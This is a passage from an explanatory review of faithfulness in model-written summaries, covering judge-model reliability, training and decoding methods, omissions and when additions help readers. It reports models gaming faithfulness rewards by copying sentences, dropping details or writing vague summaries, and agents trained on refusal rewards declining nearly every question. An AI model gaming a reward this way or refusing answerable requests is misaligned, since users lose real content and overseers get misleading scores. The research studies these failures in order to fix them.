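| Unwanted | 74 | 322 |

Tamber and colleagues also gave the judge a "benign" option, but it applied that label to only 10 of the 84 benign summaries. It labeled 51 consistent and 23 unwanted. A developer who wanted to permit true additions and block false ones could not rely on this judge.

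### Base rates

Whether a recall of 71% is good enough depends on how many false alarms come with it. The other half of balanced accuracy is specificity, the share of supported sentences that a checker accepts. For GPT-5 on VeriGray, it was

$$2 \times 0.825 - 0.71 = 0.94$$

Suppose GPT-5 checks 1,000 sentences, of which 60 are unsupported, about the rate of unfaithful sentences in its own summaries. It catches 71% of the 60, or about 43, and misses 17. It also wrongly flags 6% of the 940 supported sentences, or about 56, so fewer than half of its warnings (43 of 99) are right. On VeriGray, about 70% were right because unfaithful sentences were nearly three times as common there.

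The table repeats the calculation for other checkers, using Ding and colleagues' results.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Recall | Caught, of 60 | False alarms, of 940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with web pages | 83.6% | 72.0% | 43 | 45 |
| GPT-5 | 82.5% | 71.0% | 43 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.3% | 64.7% | 39 | 57 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 60.8% | 25.7% | 15 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60.4% | 21.3% | 13 | 5 |

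MiniCheck 7B and DeepSeek-V3 have almost the same balanced accuracy, but MiniCheck raises about eight times as many false alarms. DeepSeek-V3 misses most errors, but about three-quarters of its warnings are right.

False alarms also make summarizers look more alike than they are. If one model has 60 unsupported sentences per 1,000 and another has 30, GPT-5 flags about 99 and 80. The second model makes half as many errors but appears only a fifth better. If f is the share of sentences flagged, an evaluator can estimate the true rate π with

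$$\pi = \frac{f - 0.06}{0.71 - 0.06}$$

This recovers 6% from 9.9% and 3% from 8.0%. It works only if the judge has the same error rates on both models' summaries, and it can't identify which warnings are false.

These figures all leave out sentences that people find hard to classify. Those made up another 16% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries, so a real batch of 1,000 sentences would include about 160 on which the judge's verdict is close to arbitrary.

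A judge model can still reduce the number of sentences an editor has to check against the source. When Ding and colleagues accepted only the sentences that GPT-5 with web pages labeled as explicitly supported, they kept over 60% of all sentences, and fewer than 4% of those were hallucinated.

Raw agreement hides these problems almost completely when errors are rare. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives an example from another task, in which people and judge models decided whether 130 readouts of a coding model's goals were faithful. GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 93.8% of them, the same rate as a judge that accepted everything would have achieved, and rejected only one of the eight that people had rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed only slightly more often, on 96.2%, but rejected six of the eight. Eight cases are too few to rank the two models.

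### Judges in 2026

Newer judge models agree with people fairly well, though some of the evidence comes from tasks other than summarizing. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had nine models turn database entries about Czech and Slovak topics into sentences. The researchers and several judge models scored a sample of the sentences for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers adjusted the judge prompt on 540 sentences and tested it on 108 others. Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes large differences more than small ones.

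| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 sentences | Weighted kappa, 108 new sentences | Same score as people, new sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0.776 | 0.755 | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 48.1% |

Although the researchers had adjusted the prompt using DeepSeek, DeepSeek did worst, and its agreement fell sharply on the 108 held-out sentences. Without those sentences, the researchers might have missed how unreliable it was.

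A judge model can agree well with people overall and still be biased on the question under study. Some database entries were true, while others had facts swapped to make them false. On the sentences that people had scored, Kimi K3's scores were higher than the human ones by 0.35 points when the entry was true and by 0.16 when it was false. That 0.19-point gap is about four times the 0.05-point difference in faithfulness that Kimi K3 measured between the two kinds of entry. If the bias carries over to summaries, a judge may score a summary more generously when its source is accurate, even though faithfulness doesn't depend on the source's accuracy.

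*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two smaller judge models with experts on news summaries. Agreement with the experts on consistency with the article, measured by alpha, was 0.639 for Gemma 3 and 0.532 for Qwen 3.5. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict the experts' ratings from each judge's internal activations. For Qwen 3.5, the classifier reached 0.694, so the activations apparently contained information about faithfulness that the model's score didn't reflect. For Gemma 3, it reached only 0.557, less than the model's score did. Summaries of the same article could appear in both the training and test data, so the classifier may have learned something about the articles as well as the summaries.

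### Do judges favour their own summaries?

The evidence on whether judge models overrate their own summaries is mixed. Min and colleagues compared the scores each judge gave its own summaries with the average score other judges gave them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own summaries higher than the others did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own lower.

Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same set of responses, and none ranked itself first. o3-mini and Llama 4 Maverick both found the fewest hallucinations in responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself second, counting 31 hallucinated responses of its own and 29 by o3-mini.

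These comparisons cover models judging their own output, so they don't establish whether a judge favours other models from the same company, which may share training data and phrasing. An evaluator can reduce the risk of such bias by using judges from several companies, as Google's FACTS method does, but this won't catch errors that all the judges make.

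## How can a model be held to its source, and what does that cost?

Developers can try to make a model's summaries more faithful by changing its instructions, its training or how it chooses words, or by checking and revising each summary. Most of these methods reduce unsupported claims to some degree. But a model can also avoid unsupported claims by writing less or copying more, so the usual drawback is lost content, which a faithfulness score doesn't measure.

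### Instructions and cleaner training data

The easiest method is an instruction such as Vectara's "Do not use your internal knowledge", which adds only a few words to the prompt. It isn't reliable, because even the newest models on Vectara's leaderboard, which all get this instruction, still add unsupported claims. The leaderboard doesn't show how much the instruction helps. A badly chosen instruction can backfire. When Peters and Chin-Yee told models to avoid inaccuracies, they got more overgeneralized conclusions. Shi, Han and colleagues also objected in *Trusting Your Evidence* (2023) that prompting methods worked only on large models trained to follow instructions, but that matters less now that most models in use have such training.

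Another method is to remove bad examples from the training data. Models trained on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles and their summaries, learn to add facts because the journalists' summaries do. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) used an NLI model to discard every XSum summary that its article did not entail, which left 60% of the training set. When an 11-billion-parameter model was trained on the filtered data, the share of its summaries that passed the NLI model rose from 63.9% to 74.5%. But human raters found 31.3% of the summaries fully supported, compared with 27.3% without filtering, and that difference is within the margin of error.

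The filter was probably too lenient. The same raters found only 23.6% of the journalists' summaries fully supported, but the NLI model accepted 60%. By the raters' standard, well over half of the filtered training summaries still contained something the article did not support.

Roit and colleagues also tried keeping all the training data and adding a phrase before each article indicating whether it entailed its summary. For new articles, they always used the phrase for entailed summaries. This raised the NLI pass rate to 71.6% and barely changed ROUGE-1 (45.2, compared with 45.3), whereas filtering lowered ROUGE-1 to 43.8.

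### Choosing among candidates

Without changing the model, a developer can generate several summaries and keep the one with the highest entailment score. Maynez and colleagues did this with the four systems they had evaluated on BBC articles. The best single system, BertS2S, produced faithful summaries 26.9% of the time. Picking the highest-scoring of the four candidates raised this to 31.5% but lowered ROUGE-1 from 38.4 to 35.9.

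The drop in ROUGE partly reflects the experiment's design, since three of the four candidates came from systems that scored much lower than BertS2S. The drop also exaggerates the loss to readers, because a summary loses ROUGE points for leaving out a journalist's additions, such as the "2016" in the Zac Goldsmith example. When Maynez and colleagues trained the NLI model further on their annotators' labels, it selected about as many faithful summaries (31.7%) and ROUGE-1 recovered to 37.3.

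Selection can't help when every candidate summary is unfaithful, which must have been common here. It also multiplies the cost of generation, because the developer pays for four summaries and uses one.

### How to game an entailment score

Any method that selects or trains for entailment also favours summaries that make few claims. An empty summary is perfectly faithful because it contains no unsupported claims, and so is a copy of the source's first sentence. Maynez and colleagues warned about copying the first sentence and recommended pairing entailment with a measure such as ROUGE.

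The problem is familiar from search engines. Precision is the share of the returned results that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant documents that the engine returned. An engine that returns one safe result can have perfect precision and very low recall. For summaries, the two measures are

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{supported claims in the summary}}{\text{all claims in the summary}}$$

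$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{important claims of the source that the summary conveys}}{\text{all important claims of the source}}$$

Suppose a reader needs to learn from the ibuprofen source who took the drug and for how long, how many improved, who stopped early and why, and who paid for the study.

| Summary | Faithfulness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No text at all | No unsupported claims | 0% |
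| The source's first sentence | 100% | 25% |
| "Pain fell in 55% of participants. The maker funded the study. The trial was randomized." | 67% | 50% |
| The whole source, copied | 100% | 100% |

The last row has perfect scores but isn't a summary, so a coverage measure also needs a length limit. It should weight claims by importance, or a summary could score well by listing trivial details. It should also take those claims from the source rather than from a human reference summary, which may contain claims absent from the source. A measure based on such a reference would penalize a faithful summary for leaving them out.

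*SUMONE* (2026) builds all of this into a training reward for a model that summarizes an AI agent's past work. A model reconstructs hidden parts of the history from the summary S, and a judge model scores the precision and recall of each reconstruction. If Q(S) is the average of the two scores' sum, the reward is

$$R(S) = Q(S) - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where |S| is the summary's length, L_max is the longest length allowed and λ is the strength of the length penalty. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to keep most of the history.

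Recent results confirm that a model's faithfulness is a poor guide to its coverage. In *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking* (2026), steering one model toward conciseness cut its completeness score from 3.43 to 2.40 but left its faithfulness score at 0.94. In *SAUCE* (2026), which scores summaries of conversations for faithfulness and coverage, GPT-4o was the most faithful of four models, but DeepSeek had the best coverage.

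### Rewarding entailment in training

Roit and colleagues' main method was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes summaries, receives a score for each and adjusts to score higher. Their reward combines entailment with a penalty for drifting away from the original summarizer. For a whole summary y of article x, it adds up to

$$R = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailment} \mid x, y) + \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

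π is the model in training, π₀ is the original summarizer, and each gives the probability of writing summary y. The second term is negative when π is more likely than π₀ to write y. This discourages the model from learning to write very short or odd summaries that score well. A larger α keeps the model closer to the original.

The table gives results for the 11-billion-parameter model on BBC articles. Three raters judged each of 100 summaries for the middle three columns.

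| Training | Passes NLI model | Fully supported | Salient | Concise | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Filtered data | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 20.7 |
| Reward, α = 0.2 | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Reward, α = 0.1 | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

The least restrained version doubled the share of supported summaries, and raters also thought its summaries were better at giving the important information. The summaries remained about as easy to read, with raters finding 98.7% of them comprehensible, compared with 99.0% before. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 41.8, but this is weak evidence of a loss because so many of the references contain additions.

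A clearer drawback is that summaries lose detail. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a summary changed during training and the NLI model switched, nearly always from rejecting the summary to accepting it. In 27 of them, the summarizing model had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or a cause. In 13, it had replaced something specific with something broader, for example changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. Another summary originally reported that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a three-year-old died at a water park. The later version left out the suspicion of manslaughter and gave the boy's age as four. The NLI model rejected the first version and accepted the second, even though at least one of the two ages must be wrong.

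The model also learned to write unsupported claims that the NLI model missed. After training, 94.7% of summaries passed the NLI model, but raters found only 56.6% fully supported. The raters' strict standard accounts for some of the gap. But among 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 had small additions such as a name, number or job title, and the NLI model had accepted most of these. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, though the article never gave his job. Roit and colleagues suspect that the NLI model was using background knowledge. If so, the reward permitted true additions that the developers had meant to forbid.

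The method was also less stable for small models. A 220-million-parameter model given the same reward cut its summaries to half the length of the references, despite the penalty for drifting.

Newer rewards combine several goals from the start but differ in which goal comes first. The reward in *HARPO* (2026) gives credit for good writing only if a checker finds no hallucination in the response, so better style can't offset an invented claim. The reward in *MaxIM* (2026) puts informativeness first, but part of it keeps successive summaries consistent. Removing that part raised contradictions in chat conversations from 4.27% to 6.48%.

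### More faithful, or just more copied?

A summary that copies the source's sentences is likely to pass an entailment check. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues therefore asked in *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) whether systems reported to be more faithful restated their sources more accurately or just copied more of them.

To separate the two, they measured how faithful a model becomes through copying alone. They sorted training summaries into four groups by the share of their words that came from the article, and trained one model on each group without doing anything else to improve faithfulness. They call this share "coverage", though it doesn't measure how much of the source's content the summary keeps. Three annotators judged each model's summaries of 200 articles. The four results form a trade-off curve between faithfulness and copying. On Gigaword, a dataset of news headlines, the curve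 runs from 71.8% faithful with 50.3% of words copied to 89.2% faithful with 86.9% copied.

A system has improved only if it lies above the curve, meaning that it is more faithful than a model that copies equally often:

$$\text{effective faithfulness} = F_{\text{system}} - F_{\text{curve}}(\text{system's copying rate})$$

The table shows this applied to Gigaword, with straight lines between the four points of the curve. Loss truncation drops training examples that the model predicts unusually poorly, and DAE training uses only the words of each training summary that a checker marks as supported. The selector, Ladhak and colleagues' own system, takes one summary from each of the four models and picks the least copied one that a trained checker classifies as faithful.

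| System | Words copied | Faithful | Curve at that level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss truncation and DAE training both score three or four points higher than ordinary training, but a model that simply copied as much would have done at least as well. On the other dataset, which pairs how-to instructions with one-line summaries, DAE training did better than a model that copied as much, but loss truncation again did not. With 200 articles, differences of a point or two could be chance. The results therefore give no reason to think that loss truncation achieved anything beyond copying, though they don't prove that it didn't.

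Summaries can also be faithful without heavy copying. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgments to pick the least copied faithful summary from the four models, 98% of the Gigaword summaries were faithful, with only 63.6% of their words copied. The models could often write a faithful summary partly in new words, but identifying it was difficult.

Roit and colleagues' results meet this standard fairly well but not completely. The share of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, so some of the improvement may have come from reusing the article's words. But the copied stretches stayed short, so the model wasn't copying whole sentences.

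Current models can still learn to copy whole sentences if the reward encourages it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied models that write long answers from retrieved passages, a task close to summarizing. They first show why a reward for supported sentences encourages copying. If a model copies a share ρ of its sentences, and s_c and s_a are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the passages support, its reward is

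$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one set of human-labelled answers, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of self-written ones. At those rates, a model could raise its reward from 0.878 to 0.981 by switching from copying nothing to copying everything, without getting better at writing supported sentences.

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested two common remedies: a penalty for drifting from the original model, like Roit and colleagues' second term, and a direct penalty for copying.

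| Training | Reward | Words copied | Words per answer | Refusals | Correct short answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward for supported sentences | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

All three versions received a higher reward than the original model but gave fewer correct answers. When Pham and colleagues penalized copying, the model refused most questions or wrote sentences that needed no evidence, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

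Their own method gives a sentence credit only if the model wrote it rather than copied it, the question alone doesn't support it, and the passages do. It also compares each sentence with all the others the model sampled for that question, so a copied sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer. Across four models and five datasets, the error rate of self-written sentences fell by a median of 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%. Human annotators, working without an automatic checker, found 33.2% of one model's sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. However, the method makes models less likely to refuse, even when the passages don't contain the answer. It would also need adapting for summaries, which often have no question to test a sentence against.

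### Refusals

A model rewarded for declining to answer may refuse too often. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports that a search agent trained from scratch with a small reward (0.05) for refusals declined to answer 99.9% of the time. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found that question-answering models also refused far too often when trained only on examples where the right response was "I don't know". Training on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable examples generally worked best.

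In all these experiments, the source may not contain the answer to the question. A summarizer nearly always has something to summarize, so outright refusal should be rarer. The closest equivalent to refusal is a vague or very short summary, like those from Roit and colleagues' smallest model.

### Copied sentences can still mislead

Even a summary made entirely of copied sentences can misrepresent its source. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, all made by systems that copy sentences or parts of sentences. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries.

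One article says that most climbers who attempt Everest don't reach the top, and that they leave thousands of pounds of trash. It then says, in a sentence beginning "That's why", that an Indian army team plans to collect the trash. A system copied the sentence about failed climbers and the one beginning "That's why", but left out the part about trash in between. The summary implies that the army plans to clean the mountain because climbers fail to reach the top. Every sentence in the summary is in the article, so a checker that evaluates each one separately would probably accept them all.

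Most of the problems were milder. In 15.4% of summaries, a word such as "he" or "that" no longer had a clear meaning, and 10.7% had a broken connection, such as an opening "But" with nothing before it. The source still entails these sentences, though readers may misunderstand them. Wrong references (3.9%) and wrong connections (1.1%) produced claims that the source did not entail. Another 4.9% misled readers in other ways, such as by selecting facts that gave a false impression. The system with the fewest problems copied the first three sentences of each article, which keeps them in context but ignores the rest of the article.

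### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced, needs no training. A language model picks each word using numerical scores called logits, where a higher logit means a higher probability. The method calculates the logits twice, with and without the source, and favours words that the source makes more likely:

$$p(y_t) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) - \alpha\,\text{logit}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

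Here c is the source, x is the instruction, y_{<t} is the summary so far, and softmax turns logits into probabilities. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Shi and colleagues used α = 0.5 for summaries.

Suppose a model has written "The trial was" in a summary of the ibuprofen source and is choosing between "randomized" and "funded". The logits below are made up for illustration.

| Next word | Logit with source | Logit without source | Adjusted logit | Probability before | Probability after |
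|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| randomized | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 55% | 33% |
| funded | 2.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 45% | 67% |

"Randomized" is likely with or without the source because so many trials are randomized. The source makes "funded" much more likely, so the adjustment ranks it above "randomized".

Shi and colleagues tested eight models on CNN and BBC articles, and all eight improved on every measure, including ROUGE. On BBC articles, LLaMA-30B's score on FactKB, an automatic faithfulness measure, rose from 47.7 to 66.4. The gains were smaller for FLAN-T5, a model trained to follow instructions. Its 11-billion-parameter version rose from 29.8 to 35.0.

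The comparison favoured context-aware decoding, however, because the ordinary summaries came from random sampling. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) found that random sampling produces much less faithful summaries than beam search, which keeps several likely drafts and returns the most probable one. On BBC articles, LLaMA 3.2 had an AlignScore of 67.3 with random sampling and 86.1 with beam search. Sampling less randomly may therefore provide some of the benefit of context-aware decoding.

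The method is most useful when the source contradicts what the model learned in training. In one test, Shi and colleagues replaced the correct answer in a document with a random name and checked whether the model gave the replacement. LLaMA-30B did so 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method. A lawyer would want this behaviour in a summary of a mistaken witness statement. On unaltered documents, FLAN-T5's accuracy fell, from 85.5% to 82.5% for the larger model. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5 having trained on that dataset. But the formula also penalizes any word the model could have guessed without the source, including correct ones.

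The method requires a second calculation for every word, though this one takes less compute because it leaves out the source. The developer also needs access to the model's logits, so the method can't run through a service that returns only text. Researchers were still developing variants in 2026, including *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

### Checking and revising

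A developer who can't change the model or its decoding can still correct what it writes. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) lists two systems from 2020 that edit finished summaries. *Deploying AI for Signal Processing education* (2025) describes a more recent version in which a model drafts a response, retrieves evidence, which for a summary would be the source itself, and revises the draft to remove inconsistencies.

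The benefit depends on the checker. In the earlier example of 1,000 sentences, GPT-5 flags 43 of the 60 unsupported ones and 56 supported ones. If a program deletes those 99 sentences, 901 remain, 17 of them unsupported:

$$\frac{17}{901} \approx 1.9\%$$

The rate of unsupported sentences falls from 6% to 1.9%. If errors are independent, the share of five-sentence summaries with no unsupported sentences would rise from 73% to about 91%. But the summaries also lose 6% of their supported sentences, which could include the only mention of nausea in the ibuprofen summary.

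Rewriting flagged sentences should preserve more content than deleting them, but the rewrites may contain new errors, so they need checking too. A person could instead review just the 99 flagged sentences. This would take about a tenth of the work of reviewing all 1,000, but the reviewer would still miss the 17 errors that GPT-5 didn't flag.

Checking claims against a source is cheap. At the prices Tang and colleagues reported in 2024, checking five claims cost about four cents with GPT-4 and less than a hundredth of a cent with MiniCheck. Small entailment models are also fast, which is one reason Roit and colleagues used an NLI model for their reward rather than a question-answering metric.

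### Older and newer models

Ye and colleagues trained both old and recent models for faithfulness, so their results give some idea of which drawbacks have shrunk. They had each model write pairs of very similar summaries, then scored each summary with SummaC and a measure of sentence similarity. They trained the model to prefer the summary that both measures rated higher, and discarded the roughly three in ten pairs on which the measures disagreed. The results below are for BBC articles, and GPT-4o-mini compared 500 pairs of summaries for overall quality.

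| Model | AlignScore before | AlignScore after | ROUGE-L before | ROUGE-L after | New summary preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (2019) | 61.9 | 86.6 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 51.4% |
| GPT-J (2021) | 59.7 | 75.8 | 25.0 | 22.3 | 44.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2 (2024) | 86.1 | 88.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, small version (2025) | 82.5 | 83.2 | 14.8 | 14.0 | 39.0% |

The two newer models were already fairly faithful, so they gained little from the training, and their ROUGE scores fell less than the older models' did. But the judge preferred the original summaries to the post-training ones more often for the newer models than for the older ones. It tended to explain its choices by citing the greater detail of the summaries it preferred. Ye and colleagues consider some of that detail unnecessary, and a judge model's preferences may not match a reader's. Still, this kind of training seems to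 make a recent model's summaries slightly more faithful but noticeably less detailed.

Training a model on human preferences between summaries can make it less faithful to its source. Ye and colleagues compared their own method with this kind of training on Reddit posts, and found that preference training lowered AlignScore for all three models they tested, by between 1.2 and 11.8 points. Some of the effort a developer puts into faithfulness may therefore go toward undoing an earlier stage of training.

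All the models that Ye and colleagues and Pham and colleagues trained have under 10 billion parameters. The largest current models may respond differently.

### What gets left out

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) explains that omissions are hard to detect because a missing fact leaves no words in the summary to check. Its method changes one fact in the source and measures how the probability of the same summary changes. For the ibuprofen trial, it might replace nausea with dizziness. A summary that mentions nausea should then become much less likely, while one that doesn't should stay about as likely as before. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, the method separated summaries that included a fact from those that omitted it with an AUC of 76 to 83, where guessing gives 50.

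Judge models have difficulty detecting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested them on notes by AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write them up. With one exception, the judges could tell what a note contained but were close to chance on what it omitted. A developer who uses such a judge to revise summaries could therefore remove invented claims without noticing that the revisions had also removed important facts.

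Medicine has the best counts of omissions because clinicians have checked notes by hand. In 2025, Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences of model-written clinical notes from 18 experimental set-ups. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, they found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%, and considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect a patient's diagnosis or care. The two rates may not be directly comparable, since an omitted fact comes from the consultation and isn't in any sentence of the note. Their hallucination rate is the lowest in the range that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives for medical summaries, which runs from 1.47% to 61.6%.

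Counts of omissions depend heavily on how thoroughly someone looks for them. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes already in use, cites an earlier audit of five products in which omissions made up 76% of errors. The 2026 audit reported a far lower share, even though its search found 1,284 possible omissions. Its checking process confirmed only 6.1% of these, compared with 24.6% of possible fabrications. The companion paper on judge models suggests that this strict process missed real omissions.

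Clinicians confirmed many more omissions when they reviewed a list of candidates. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two board-certified clinicians both reviewed the ten most likely omissions from each of 25 model-written hospital summaries. They agreed on at least one clinically meaningful omission in 24 of the 25, with an average of 2.84 per summary. A GPT-5-mini judge pipeline, given the same summaries and number of guesses, found an agreed omission in only 12 of them.

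Every summary leaves something out, so these figures don't measure how many facts the models omitted because of instructions or training to avoid additions. To measure that, researchers would need to compare strict and permissive versions of the same summarizer at the same length and have experts count both the invented claims and the omissions.

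## When do readers need something the source does not say?

A summary can keep every important point of its source and still leave out something its reader needs. A child may not know what an artery is, and a summary based only on a paper's text won't mention that the journal later retracted it. Adding a definition carries little risk, because few readers would mistake it for something the source reported. Corrections, warnings and explanations are riskier, and models get enough of them wrong that readers need to know which sentences the model added.

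### Three positions

Maynez and colleagues argue that hallucinations are "acceptable if they lead to better summaries" and if they are true given the document and background knowledge. People summarize in their own words and draw on what they know. A summary for a particular audience should also reflect an understanding of that audience. Their example of a sports writer who enlivens a report with knowledge of the game is less convincing, because a journalist reporting on a match isn't summarizing someone else's text.

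*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2022) gives a better example. A BBC article about asylum seekers referred to "Mr Juncker", and a model's summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The title and first name were correct, and a reader who had never heard of Juncker would learn why his proposals mattered.

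On the strict position, readers take a summary as a report of what the source says, so even a true addition misleads them about the source. Suppose a model summarizes ten small trials of ibuprofen and writes "Ibuprofen relieves knee pain" in every summary, because it learned this in training. A doctor who reads the summaries will think all ten trials found this, when perhaps only two did. Even if the claim is true, the doctor will overestimate how much evidence these trials provide for it.

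*Faithful by Design* gives another reason for strictness in medicine: the absence of a finding from a trial record is informative. The ibuprofen report doesn't mention stomach bleeding, a known risk of the drug. If a summary adds this risk, the reader learns something useful but may assume that the researchers looked for it. A patient deciding whether to take the tablets might accept that possible misunderstanding in exchange for the warning, but someone judging the quality of the trial should not.

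A compromise is to allow additions that the summary marks as coming from elsewhere, as in "Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding, although this report does not mention it." The patient gets the warning, and the person judging the trial learns that the report has a gap. This answers the strict objection that readers could mistake the warning for a finding of the trial. But it makes the summary longer, and the model has to identify which of its claims are additions.

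### Definitions and explanations

People who rewrite texts for less expert readers often add material. Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, studied 1,042 news articles that professional editors had rewritten for schoolchildren. They used software to find sentences with no close match in the original, then had people check 4,178 of these, about two-thirds of the total. The checkers confirmed 1,299 as additions, so the true number is higher.

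In one article, a scientist says that some mummies still have arteries, and that researchers can sometimes tell whether the arteries had hardened. The children's version adds a definition, "An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body," and a claim that the artery could show whether the person had been healthy. The definition would be true in any article, and a child is unlikely to credit the scientist with discovering it. The claim about health is an inference about this research, so a reader would naturally attribute it to the scientist.

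Srikanth and Li rated how closely each addition depended on its article, with 406 rated low, 423 medium and 470 high. An exemption for definitions would therefore cover only part of what editors add, and the rest includes the sentences that readers are most likely to misattribute.

*Elaborative Simplification as Implicit Questions Under Discussion* (2023) concedes that such additions are hallucinations, since the original text doesn't contain them. It treats each one as the answer to a question the text implicitly raises. In the mummy article, one such question would be "What is an artery?" This suggests that an addition is relevant if it answers a question the text would raise for a reader. For example, a reader of the knee-pain trial may well wonder what ibuprofen is.

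Srikanth and Li point out that an explanation after every sentence might help children but be unnecessary for adults who know the subject. One solution is to let readers select a word and request a definition. They get only the definitions they need, and the summary itself can include only claims from its source.

Medical summaries for the public contain many explanations besides definitions. Of the 1,213 explanations that You and Guo found, 533 gave background, 512 described methods or results, and only 82 were definitions. About two-thirds of the 1,213 were absent from the abstract.

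A writer who describes a result missing from the abstract presumably took it from the full review. If so, the result counts as an addition only because You and Guo used the abstract as the source. A checker with the full review could verify it, and the writer broke no rule by including it.

### Missing context

Some well-known examples of useful additions have a similar explanation. Juncker's title and the "2016" in the summary of the Zac Goldsmith article both come from XSum, where the articles lack their opening sentences. A summarizer with the whole Goldsmith article could have included the year without adding anything. The opening sentence of the Juncker article probably gave his title, since news stories usually give a person's full name and position at the first mention.

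Readers also lose context as time passes. The Goldsmith article reports that the mayor of London will step down "next year". A summary that repeats those words is faithful, but anyone who reads it much later will get the wrong year. If the model receives the publication date with the text, it can work out the year from the source. Developers can avoid many additions by giving the model everything the original readers had, including the headline and the date. In the earlier formula, this enlarges D, the source, instead of K, the permitted background knowledge, so a checker can compare the summary's claims with the source.

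Knowledge that the original readers already had is harder to supply. Golf followers knew what Jack Nicklaus's green jackets meant, so the article didn't need to explain them. A summary for other readers needs to explain them, but even a longer version of the article probably wouldn't include the explanation. The same is true of a specialist's abbreviation or a local politician's party. The model has to get this information from background knowledge or another document.

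### False and retracted sources

Suppose a journal retracts the ibuprofen report because somebody invented the data. A faithful summary will still state that pain fell in 55% of participants. This matches the source, but it misleads a patient who acts on it.

Silently correcting a source is worse than adding to it, because the summary then contradicts the source it is supposed to report. If a web page dates Google's founding to 2001 and the summary gives 1998, the reader learns the right year but thinks the page had it right. A reader deciding whether to trust the page needs to know about the mistake.

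When a source contains an error, marking the correction is clearly better than repeating the error or silently fixing it. "The page gives 2001, but Google was founded in 1998" reports the source accurately and gives the reader the correct date. A checker can test the first half against the page and the second half against other evidence. The permissive position is less helpful here because it accepts a claim only if it is true given both the document and background knowledge, which disagree about the date.

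A model can't reliably warn about retractions from memory. A journal may retract a paper after the model's training ends, and false warnings could easily outnumber correct ones because retractions are rare. Suppose one paper in 1,000 has been retracted, and a model recognizes every retraction but wrongly flags 1% of the others. Over 1,000 summaries, it would give one correct warning and about ten false ones, each of which could damage a researcher's reputation. A program that looks up the paper in a retraction database should make far fewer mistakes, and it gives the reader a source for the warning.

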